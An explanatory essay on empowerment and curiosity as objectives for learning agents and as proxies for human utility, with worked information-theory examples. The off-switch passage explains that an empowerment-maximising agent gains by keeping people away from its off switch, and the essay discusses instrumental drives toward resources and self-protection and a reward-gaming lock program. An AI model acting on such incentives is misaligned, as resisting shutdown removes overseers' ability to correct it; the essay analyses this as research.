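# Empowerment and curiosity as objectives for learning agents and as stand-ins for human utility

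## Background on agents, information and utility

Researchers have proposed empowerment and curiosity as objectives for learning agents with no assigned task. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions over a set period can carry into later states of the world. Less formally, it measures how much the agent could change the world. A curiosity reward is one that the agent computes for itself, from its surprise at what happens or from what it has learned. Engineers have used both to get simulated creatures and game-playing programs to explore and learn skills. In autumn 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI could serve people by raising their empowerment, without learning their values in detail.

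Judging whether that could work requires ideas from two older fields. Reinforcement learning describes an agent that acts and collects rewards, and information theory measures information in bits. A single example can illustrate most of these ideas. A visitor is in a large building where every room has doors to other rooms and a computer program controls the locks.

### Agents, rewards and time

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. The visitor and the program that runs the locks are both agents. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here means the room the visitor is in and which doors are unlocked. Her actions are whatever she can do at each step, such as walking through a door or staying put. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in every state. Always taking the leftmost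 unlocked door is a policy, and so is choosing by rolling a die.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A utility function is broader and scores situations, or whole sequences of events, by how strongly the agent prefers them. A person's utility here means how well things go by her own goals, whether or not anyone has written them down.

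Rewards that come at different times need a common scale. The usual device is the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard sum that an agent tries to maximize on average, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

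A small γ makes an agent care mostly about immediate rewards, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and a large one gives the future more weight. Suppose a vending machine one step away is worth 4 to the visitor and a canteen three steps away is worth 10. At γ = 0.9 the vending machine counts for 3.6 and the canteen for 7.29, so she walks to the canteen. If her tastes are the same but she is less patient, with γ = 0.5, the figures are 2 and 1.25, so she goes to the vending machine. Her choice switches at a γ of about 0.63.

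The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which a measure or plan is calculated, and anything beyond it is ignored. With a horizon of two steps, the canteen is too far ahead to affect her plan, however patient she is.

To plan, she needs a world model, a learned way of predicting the results of her actions. Hers is a rough mental floor plan, and it can be wrong. If she believes that an unlocked door is locked, she will plan around it just as if it were locked. Much of the later argument about empowerment depends on this difference between what a person could do and what she knows she could do.

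So far the rewards have come from outside the agent, from a canteen or from a designer who wants a task done. Intrinsic motivation is any objective that an agent computes from its own experience instead of from an assigned task, and empowerment and curiosity are two kinds. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the difference with two students, one who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. Intrinsic motivation can help when assigned rewards are rare. If the only reward in the building lies behind the twelfth door in a particular sequence, an agent that tries doors at random will probably never find it, and so will have nothing to learn from. An agent that is rewarded for seeing a new room, or for reaching a junction with many exits, has a reason to keep moving.

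### Measuring information

Claude Shannon gave information a mathematical definition in the 1940s, and it leaves meaning out entirely. To gain information is to lose uncertainty. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so each halving of the possibilities is worth one bit. Entropy is the average over all the outcomes of some uncertain event $X$:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

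For a fair coin this comes to ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If the visitor is equally likely to leave by any of four doors, her choice has an entropy of 2 bits. If she uses the four doors with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* carries out this calculation with coloured marbles. If she always uses the same door, the entropy is zero, because an observer learns nothing by watching her leave.

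Mutual information measures how much one event reduces uncertainty about another. Write $H(X\mid Y)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after someone has seen $Y$. Then

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose the visitor comes to a panel with two buttons, one for the left door and one for the right. The wiring has a fault, and one press in ten, at random, opens the wrong door. A colleague down the corridor can see which door opens but not which button she pressed. If she presses the two buttons equally often, he starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the button. Once he sees a door open he can guess the button with 90% confidence, and the uncertainty left in a 90:10 guess is

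$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

The sight of the door has therefore removed about 0.53 bits.

That figure depends on how she behaves. Let her press the left button nine times in ten and the mutual information drops to about 0.21 bits, because the colleague could have guessed most of her presses without looking. If she only ever presses left, it is zero, although the panel has not changed. To describe the panel itself, one takes the best case over every way she might use it. This is channel capacity:

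$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The even split is the best case for the faulty panel, and the capacity is about 0.53 bits per press. MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) gives the same figure for a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten. His general formula for an error rate $f$ is $C = 1 - H_2(f)$, where $H_2(f)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $f$.

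A panel that works 90% of the time carries just over half a bit per press because the colleague doesn't know which presses went wrong. If a lamp lit up at every fault, he could correct them all, and the panel would carry the full bit. Shannon's theorem shows that, without the lamp, the visitor can still send messages with almost no errors at a rate of up to about 53 bits per hundred presses, by spreading each message over a long run of presses. This doesn't help someone who presses once to get through a door, who still has a 10% chance of getting the wrong room.

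Channel capacity is suited to measuring what an agent could do, rather than what it happens to do. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment as the capacity of a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is its later sensor readings. Other work uses later states of the world as the output instead.

This measure doesn't take into account whether a visitor knows which button opens which door. If the panel's two wires are swapped, every press opens the wrong door. The error rate is then 100%, but the formula gives a capacity of exactly 1 bit, the same as for a panel that works correctly. A visitor who knows about the swap can still reach either room, while one who trusts the labels ends up in the wrong room every time.

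### Common means and unknown goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) tend to seek the same means, such as resources and options. For example, if three people enter a building looking for the archive, the canteen and the way out, each has good reason to accept a master key.

Klyubin and colleagues collected examples from outside computing of ways to gain or keep options. High status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello try to maintain their mobility, the number of moves open to them. The researchers' rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't know what to do is to seek more status, money and control.

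The claim is about tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. The key is worthless to a person who wants to stay in the room she is already in, and it has negative value for a dieter who has asked the caretaker to keep the canteen locked after six. What follows from the claim depends heavily on how common such cases are and whether they get rarer as people look further ahead.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes both a worrying and a hopeful implication for AI. Gathering resources and influence may be useful to an AI with almost any goal, so a selfish system and a helpful one could look alike from the outside. But a helpful AI may not need to know what a stranger wants, because it could give them resources and influence that are useful for many goals.

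That would save a lot of work, because telling an AI what people value has proved difficult at every stage. The simplest method is to write the reward function by hand, but Klyubin and colleagues complained that designers have to build and adjust such functions afresh for each system and task. Hand-built rewards also usually require expert knowledge and, as Aubret and colleagues note, often cause unexpected errors. A reward that guides a navigating agent at every step requires the designer to work out the shortest path first, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve. In the building, a lock program that earns a point for each door it opens in front of the visitor could score highly by opening and shutting the same door. A program that earns points for getting her to her destination quickly might lock the scenic route when she wants a stroll.

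The AI could instead learn her values by watching her, but her actions depend on what she believes as well as what she wants. If she walks past an unlocked door, she may have no interest in the room or she may think the door is locked, and the AI can't tell which from that action alone.

Some of people's values are also likely to change, so Cannell worries that an AI that fixed today's values in place could do lasting damage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose influence over their own beliefs and choices when they use AI assistants, draws on psychotherapy to reach a related position. It treats values as something each person has to discover, and opposes training assistants to embody a predetermined set of good ones. The evidence for these worries is uneven. Hand-written rewards go wrong often enough that engineers expect it, but the fear that learned values would fail just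 as badly is more a judgement about systems nobody has built yet.

### How the ideas developed

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described curious agents, which earn reward where their world models are failing or improving and so seek out things they can learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in two papers in 2005. They wanted a general principle of adaptive behaviour that might help an organism survive without a separate drive for every need, and they tested their idea on simulated agents on grids and in mazes. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that AI systems with widely varying goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Cannell credits Omohundro with an early version of instrumental convergence for AI, and sees the same principle in the earlier Hertfordshire papers.

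Researchers took longer to move from an agent's own empowerment to someone else's. In 2017, five years before Cannell's posts, Christoph Salge and Polani discussed a machine that looks after one person's empowerment. Cannell writes that he came upon the idea while working on an earlier post and only later found that researchers from Oxford and DeepMind had tested a version of it in simulation.

Formal and experimental work increased in 2025. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argued that empowerment and two rival accounts of intrinsic motivation are all forms of one principle, seeking variety within limits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaced channel capacity with a measure of how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals, given what they know and expect. *Training LLM Agents to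 Empower Humans* (2025) stayed closer to the original measure and trained a language model to help people write code without guessing what they were trying to build. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extended the goal-based approach to whole populations, with a rule for weighing one person's power against another's.

The measure was changed partly because of what capacity ignores. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* objects that the older definition ignores the limits on people's reasoning and whether they attain their goals. The visitor who trusts the labels on the swapped panel has this problem. *Who's in Charge?* describes a different case, in which a person lets an AI write her comment for a public consultation and the comment misstates her position. She could have sent one that says what she thinks, and still can, but what she did no longer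 expresses her values. In the ordinary case, though, whether a person gets where she wants to go depends on whether she has the key. The question is which kind of case is typical, and so when more empowerment for a person means a better outcome by her own goals.

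## How empowerment is defined and calculated

Researchers use several versions of empowerment, which can give different scores to the same situation. All of them descend from the definition that Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005. With later states of the world as the output, it reads:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n}\mid S_t=s)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, at time $t$, and $n$ is the horizon. $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, which the formula treats as a single message, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state $n$ steps later. $I$ is again mutual information and, as with any channel capacity, the maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ on the possible sequences. The environment fixes how likely each later state is after each sequence.

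Mutual information is symmetric, so the quantity inside the maximum can also be written as $H(S_{t+n})-H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)$. Kiefer interprets the two terms as variety and control. The first is large when many different outcomes are possible, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. A spectator at a roulette table sees plenty of variety but controls none of it, so her empowerment over the wheel is zero. Her empowerment over a door that opens whatever she does is also zero, because there is only one possible outcome.

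### The open grid

Suppose the visitor is on a large floor of square rooms with a door in every wall. At each step she can go left, right, forward or back, or stay where she is, and nothing ever goes wrong. Her actions then settle where she ends up, so $H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)$ is zero and only the variety term is left. Variety is greatest when every room she could end up in is equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out, the formula for a deterministic world therefore reduces to a count:

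$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\log_2(\text{number of states reachable in } n \text{ steps})$$

On a grid without edges, an agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ rooms within $n$ steps, which is 5 rooms for one step and 13 for two. Its two-step empowerment in the middle of the floor is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 rooms within two steps, so its empowerment there is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

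The 25 two-step sequences end in only 13 different rooms. Five of the sequences bring her back to where she started, while just one takes her to the room two doors straight ahead. If she picked among the 25 uniformly at random, she would finish where she began a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that the distribution that maximizes the mutual information weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same place. Each of the five sequences that return her to the start gets a probability of 1/65, and the one that takes her two doors straight ahead gets 1/13, so all 13 rooms are equally likely.

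*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls this distribution a device for scoring the state. It does not describe how an empowerment-seeking agent acts. Such an agent scores the states it could move to and heads for the one with the highest score. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) sets out the classical loop for continuous systems, in which the agent estimates the capacity, finds the direction in which it rises, acts, and repeats. On the grid, an agent that starts in the corner moves through rooms with 6, 8, 11, 12 and finally 13 rooms in reach. It stops there because no neighbouring room scores higher, and does not go on to visit any of the 13 rooms.

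Noise reduces the visitor's empowerment. Suppose that one time in ten, whatever she does, the locks malfunction and she ends up in a room picked at random from those in reach. Her empowerment falls from 3.70 to 2.93 bits in the middle of the floor, and from 2.58 to 1.98 bits in the corner. If the locks malfunction half the time, her empowerment in the middle is 1.05 bits. If they always malfunction, it is zero, even though she may still end up in any of the 13 rooms. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. With a 10% malfunction rate, the effective number for the middle of the floor therefore falls from 13 rooms to 7.6.

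One example is a world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap that the agent can never leave. From the state beside the trap, the effective number of outcomes is 2 at every horizon from one step to five. At five steps, giving all 32 action sequences equal probability instead of taking the maximum would reduce the number to 1.14, because most of the sequences end in the trap. Taking the maximum prevents a large number of bad or redundant options from obscuring a good one. However, the formula counts the trap itself as one of the two outcomes, so a room beside an open lift shaft can score slightly higher than the same room beside a wall.

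### Calculating it in small and large worlds

In a deterministic world the agent can simply count states. With noise it has to search for the best distribution, and the standard method for small worlds is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It runs as follows:

1. Start with any distribution that gives every action sequence some probability. Equal shares will do, but a sequence that starts at zero stays there.
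2. For each sequence $a$, work out how far its outcomes stand out from those of the whole mix:

$$d(a)=\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{\sum_{b}p(s'\mid b)\,p(b)}$$

3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Take the average of $d(a)$ under the new distribution as the estimate of empowerment, and repeat until it stops changing.

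Suppose a panel has two buttons. The left button always opens the left door, and the right button opens either the left or the right door with equal probability.

| | Share of left presses | Share of right presses | $d$ for left | $d$ for right | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
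| In the limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm moves probability towards the more reliable button until both have the same $d$, at which point no further shift can help.

The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps. Five actions make 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten, and Jung and colleagues say the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from the states where those end. The number of states is a worse problem for an agent that sees through a camera. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, too many for any algorithm to list.

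Mohamed and Rezende avoid the list by calculating a figure that cannot exceed the true mutual information and then pushing it as high as possible. In the last section a colleague down the corridor watched which door opened and guessed which button the visitor had pressed. Let $q(a\mid s',s)$ be the probability that some such guesser gives to the action sequence $a$ after seeing where it started and ended. Then

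$$I(A^n;S_{t+n}\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A^n\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A^n\mid S_{t+n},s)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what actually happens. The two sides are equal when the guesser's probabilities are exactly right, and any error makes the right side smaller. Take the panel that opens the wrong door one press in ten, with a capacity of 0.53 bits. A guesser who is 90% confident in what the door suggests gets the full 0.53. One who is 80% confident gets 0.48, and one who is 99% confident gets 0.32.

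In their system, which needs no model of how the world works, the guesser is a neural network called the decoder. It learns from records of where the agent started, what it did and where it ended up. A second network, the source, proposes action sequences. Training alternates between improving the decoder's ability to recover the actions and shifting the source towards sequences that the decoder can recover. The decoder can identify a sequence only if its result is distinctive, so the source comes to produce such sequences more often. A further output learns to predict a state's empowerment directly, so that the agent doesn't have to repeat the search.

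Mohamed and Rezende compared the estimates with exact values from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in simulated rooms with at most 400 positions. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the same places, such as the centre of a large room and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, presumably because the estimates were off by a similar amount everywhere. That error matters little if the agent only needs to find the state with the highest empowerment. This comparison was only possible in worlds small enough to solve exactly. In a larger world, a low estimate could mean either that the agent has little influence or that the decoder hasn't learned to recognise that influence.

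In a continuous world with no randomness, every slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, and empowerment can be infinite, as Belikov (2026) shows in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise, which they interpret as the limited resolution of real sensors or motors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also adds noise, and treats the effects of actions as roughly linear near the present state. The capacity can then be calculated exactly by a method called water-filling, which divides a limited amount of effort among the directions in which the agent can change the future state. If a direction receives effort $P$, has its effect multiplied by $g$, and has noise of variance $N$, it contributes $\tfrac12\log_2(1+g^2P/N)$ bits.

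Empowerment in a continuous world depends partly on the noise level $N$ that the designer picks, and this choice can change which state has more empowerment. Suppose one state offers a single direction with $g^2=9$, another offers two directions with $g^2=1$, and the agent has one unit of effort. At $N=1$, the first state has 1.66 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.58. At $N=0.01$, the first has 4.91 bits and the second has 5.67.

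### Feedback and the horizon

So far the agent has chosen its whole sequence of actions in advance, which is the open-loop version of empowerment. In the closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent sees along the way. Suppose a panel has two buttons, each opening the door to a different room. The wires are swapped at random half the time, and a lamp shows when they are. If a visitor must choose a button before seeing the lamp, her choice doesn't change the odds of ending up in either room, so her open-loop empowerment over the room is zero. If she can look at the lamp first, she can choose the room, and her closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

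Feedback also makes it harder to tell influence from imitation. Belikov describes a robot that sees a run of cards, waves left for red and right for black, and leaves the cards in a stack. Anyone can later work out every wave from the stack, so the mutual information between actions and outcome is as high as one bit per card, although the robot has influenced nothing. Closed-loop definitions deal with this by using directed information, which counts only the dependence between actions and what follows them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces this version to work by Philippe Capdepuy and takes it as the right starting point. Some of the proofs about human empowerment also rely on it.

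*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that the closed-loop score over the whole path is never lower than the open-loop one. Salge and colleagues expected the two to differ little in most settings, and thought the closed-loop version would take much more computation. The difference may be small in mazes where nothing unexpected happens, but it is less likely to be small for people, who rarely commit to a plan without adjusting it as they go.

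The horizon matters at least as much. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a 10-by-10 maze at several horizons. With one step, scores ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls around each cell, so a cell in a tiny locked room could score as high as one in an open field. With five steps, scores ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits and were highest in the well-connected parts of the maze. With 100 steps, Salge and colleagues note, the agent can get from any cell to any other. Every cell then scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because an all-powerful agent finds every situation equally good.

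A short horizon can also miss influence. In an example from Belikov, the final reading depends on whether two binary actions differ, like a light with a switch at each end of a corridor. If the first switch has been set at random and out of sight, an observer who knows only the position of the second can't infer whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. The one-step scores therefore add up to zero, while the two-step score is 1 bit.

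### Echoes, secret keys and off switches

The 2005 papers used the agent's own sensor reading as the output, so the score depends on what the agent can sense. On an open grid with a horizon of five steps, every cell scores 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues add a box that the agent can push, cells near it score up to 7.79 bits if the agent's sensor reports where the box is, but still 5.93 if it doesn't. It seems reasonable not to count influence that the agent can't perceive.

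Empowerment is a problematic measure when the sensor picks up the agent's own output. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* observes that a simple echo command gives an agent in a text world nearly the highest possible score, and that a mirror does much the same in a three-dimensional world. When an agent types ten lower-case letters into a program that prints them back, 47 bits pass from its actions to its sensors, as many as if it could choose freely among 141 trillion rooms.

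Cannell proposes using the state of the world as the output, so that sensor readings are only a small part of the target. This removes the special advantage of echoes, but the formula still doesn't account for whether a change to the world matters. Belikov points out that a robot with a notebook can score highly by filling it with random symbols, and an agent can get stuck on any toy that has many settings and responds predictably.

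A designer could specify which parts of the state count, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does, but that brings back some of the case-by-case design that Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent will solve the problem and would change its surroundings instead. If actions use up energy, and low energy makes them unreliable, an agent that stays with its toy loses empowerment and has to leave to recharge, though it can return to the toy afterwards.

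Another problem is that the formula counts actions that are possible but that nobody could work out. In Cannell's cryptocurrency example, you could type certain fairly short strings of characters today and gain control of billions of dollars. The formula treats that money almost as if it were in your bank account.

For example, a safe with a six-digit code has a million possible codes, and only one opens it. The maximising distribution puts half its probability on the right code, so anyone standing in front of the safe has 1 bit of empowerment, whether or not they know the code. If a visitor guesses at random, her choice of code carries only about 0.00002 bits of information about whether the safe opens. Maximising made sense in the three-state world because an agent that knew its surroundings could use the rare useful sequence. The visitor doesn't know the code, so the maximum overstates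 her influence.

Salge and colleagues describe a version that accounts for what the agent knows by averaging over the states of the world she can't tell apart before taking the maximum. To someone without the safe's code, every code has the same one-in-a-million chance of working, so her choice carries no information about whether the safe opens and her score is zero. Someone who has the code keeps the full bit. This version fails for the visitor who confidently trusts the wrong labels on a swapped panel, because her mistaken model also gives her 1 bit. It also doesn't fully handle the cryptocurrency example. Someone without a wallet's secret key could in principle calculate it from public records, but she lacks the computing time, and averaging over possible worlds doesn't account for that.

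*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) restricts the maximum to action sequences that fit within a starting budget, which it calls feasible empowerment. But typing a secret code takes little effort, so the budget would also have to cover the effort of finding it. Cannell would count only the states an agent is likely to be able to reach, given a realistic model of its own computing power, and he expects practical approximations to help to some degree. An estimator like Mohamed and Rezende's probably does help, because a code that the source network has never produced will add little to the estimate. For the same reason, a code that the visitor could get by asking at reception may also add little.

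Finally, the formula assumes that the agent stands outside the world and can always send any sequence of actions into it. Cannell objects that real agents are physical things that someone could take apart or unplug. Klyubin and colleagues gave a partial answer for an animal that a predator might eat. Once the animal is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

The same treatment works for an off switch, as long as the world model includes one. If there is a 20% chance that someone cuts the power before the agent's actions take effect, its empowerment in the middle of the grid falls from 3.70 bits to 2.96. The agent can regain the difference by keeping people away from the switch, and Salge and colleagues describe aversion to death as a natural result of maximising empowerment. Cannell's fuller fix has the agent learn a model of itself in which "action" means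 physical influence on the world, not whatever it writes to a particular place in memory. Without such a model, the agent could keep counting its commands as actions after someone had disconnected the wire that carries them.

Cannell thinks these objections matter little for safety because any powerful AI will have to overcome them anyway. That is plausible when the AI is modelling itself, since a planner that overrated its own abilities would keep failing. But to raise a person's empowerment, an AI also needs a model of what she could work out and what she would think of trying, and it could plan well for itself without one.

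## Curiosity and the theory of efficient active learning

The empowerment calculations so far relied on knowing which button opens which door and how often each button fails. An agent in an unfamiliar building has to find this out, and it does so by active learning, which means choosing which observations to collect. The agent receives a curiosity reward for these choices, and researchers have mainly used three versions of it.

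### Surprise, information and compression

The simplest version is prediction error. The agent's world model gives a probability to each thing it might observe next, and the agent earns most when it observes something the model thought unlikely:

$$r_{\text{error}}=\log_2\frac{1}{p(o\mid h,a)}$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history, $a$ is its latest action and $o$ is the observation that follows. If the model predicts a single outcome instead of probabilities, a program can use the distance between the predicted outcome and the actual one.

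Expected information gain is how much an agent expects an action to reduce its uncertainty about how the world works. Write $\Theta$ for the unknown facts about the world. Then

$$G(a)=H(\Theta\mid h)-\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(\Theta\mid h,a,o)\big]$$

The first term is the agent's current uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty it expects to have left after acting and observing the result. Their difference is the mutual information between the unknown facts and the next observation.

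The third version is compression progress, which Schmidhuber (2008) set out in *Driven by Compression Progress*. The agent stores everything it has ever observed and keeps trying to describe that record in fewer bits. Whenever it finds a shorter description, the number of bits saved is its reward:

$$r_{\text{progress}}=L_{\text{old}}(D)-L_{\text{new}}(D)$$

$D$ is the record, and $L$ is the length of its description before and after the improvement. Schmidhuber's example of a large reward is Newton's law of gravity, because one short rule replaces many separate records of falling objects.

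The versions differ for an agent that can toss a coin or pull a lever. The agent knows that the coin is fair. It also knows that the lever either always shows heads or always shows tails, and that the two are equally likely. Each coin toss gives 1 bit of surprise but no information gain, because the agent already knows the coin is fair. The first pull of the lever gives 1 bit of each, and later pulls give neither.

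Compression progress also depends on when the agent notices a pattern. Suppose the agent had not known that the lever was stuck, and had stored ten identical results as ten bits. After noticing the pattern, it could store them as roughly one bit plus a short rule, and its reward would be about nine bits. Ten coin tosses would still take about ten bits, so they would bring little or no reward. An ideal reasoner draws every conclusion from its data at once, but a real learner may store millions of digits of π before it recognises them, and compression progress rewards it for doing so.

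### Why noise captures some curious agents

If an agent is rewarded for prediction error and has a hundred actions to divide between the coin and the lever, it can earn about 100 bits from the coin but only 1 from the lever. It will therefore keep tossing the coin for as long as it is allowed to.

The average surprise from an action has two parts:

$$H(O\mid h,a)=G(a)+H(O\mid\Theta,h,a)$$

The last term is the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works. For the coin the equation is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the lever it is 1 = 1 + 0. A prediction-error agent is rewarded for both parts, while an information-seeking agent is rewarded only for the part that learning can remove.

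Most real cases lie between the coin and the lever. One example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. The first toss gives 0.28 bits of information. After ten tosses that split evenly, the next one gives 0.06 bits, and after a hundred it gives 0.007. The surprise stays at 1 bit throughout. An agent that seeks information will toss this coin for a while and then switch to a more informative action.

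Schmidhuber makes the same point with a dark room, which is perfectly predictable, and a screen of white noise, which is perfectly unpredictable. He calls both boring because neither allows further compression. In 1990 he rewarded agents for raw surprise, measured by prediction error, but he moved to rewarding improvement of the predictor in 1991 and change in the agent's beliefs in 1995.

The approximations that programs use can still reward noise. In one that Belikov gives, the program measures the prediction error on an observation, updates the model, and rewards the fall in error on that same observation. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a coin, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. A toss of heads cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.45. If tails follows, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495. The agent gets a small reward on every toss but learns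 nothing that helps it predict the next one. Testing the improvement on fresh observations would remove this reward, but the agent would have to collect them.

Another of Belikov's remedies is to train a network to work out the agent's action from the states before and after it. Such a network tends to keep only the features of the world that the agent can affect, and the program can then calculate surprise from those features alone. This excludes a flickering screen across the room, but it also excludes other things the agent can't affect, such as the weather, which might still be worth knowing about.

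The result also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Belikov points out that if information gain is measured over the present state of the world instead of its rules, a fair die yields 2.58 bits per throw, because the agent learns which face is up. A book of random digits is harder to rule out as a source of information gain. Each digit is a lasting fact about the world, so an information-seeking agent could read to the last page. An agent that seeks compression would probably stop sooner, since the digits it has read don't help it compress the rest.

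### Choosing the next experiment

In Bayesian experimental design, statisticians use expected information gain to plan research. The researcher lists the possible explanations and gives each a probability, then works out what each one predicts for every experiment she could run. She runs the experiment with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities and starts again.

Choosing more informative tests can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a caretaker has 1,024 circuit breakers, one of which feeds a certain lamp, and he can switch off any group of them and see whether the lamp goes out. If he tests one breaker at a time, the first test has an expected information gain of 0.011 bits, and he needs about 512 tests on average. If he switches off half of the remaining candidates each time, every test gives 1 bit, and he finds the breaker after ten tests. No method can average fewer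 than ten, because he needs 10 bits and a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1.

However, an agent that considers only its next action can fail. If it has pulled every lever in its room, each single action has an expected gain of zero, even though there may be fifty untried levers at the end of the corridor. The agent has to plan several steps ahead to have a reason to walk there. Information gain suits this kind of planning because the expected gain from two observations equals the expected gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second, given the first.

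An active learner is efficient if it needs few observations. It is universal if it needs no task-specific reward and can learn any world that a computer program could produce. Experimental design makes the caretaker efficient, but only because his list of possibilities was correct. If the lamp runs on a battery, he won't discover this by testing the breakers. A universal learner would need a list that included every world a program could produce.

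### AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, has such a list. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards. AIXI gives each world $\nu$ a starting weight of

$$w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. A world whose program is ten bits shorter therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them. It then averages over all the programs, each by its weight, and chooses the action that leads to the most expected reward.

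This way of weighing programs is very efficient when the learner only watches and predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite the standard bound that if a forecaster who knows the true odds makes $E$ errors on average, the learner makes at most $E$ plus a number on the order of $\sqrt{E}$. If $E$ is 10,000, the excess is at most a constant times 100.

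The theory is weaker when the learner has to act. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* claimed that AIXI would behave optimally in any computable environment. But Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its starting weights, so it doesn't always approach optimal behaviour. Similarly, a visitor who is convinced that an untried door opens onto a lift shaft will never open it, and so will never learn that it leads to the canteen. AIXI also needs somebody to supply the reward.

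In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau removed the reward and described an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He placed it halfway between pure prediction and AIXI. This first design was an entropy-seeker, which seeks whatever is hardest to predict with its mixture of programs. That works in a deterministic world, because surprise there always comes from something the agent has yet to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are the same objective in such a world. If the world includes chance, such as a coin flip, the entropy-seeker behaves like the prediction-error agent.

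*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore uses expected information gain instead, calculated over the whole list of programs. Its agent doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids inescapable traps, presumably because an agent in a trap has nothing left to learn.

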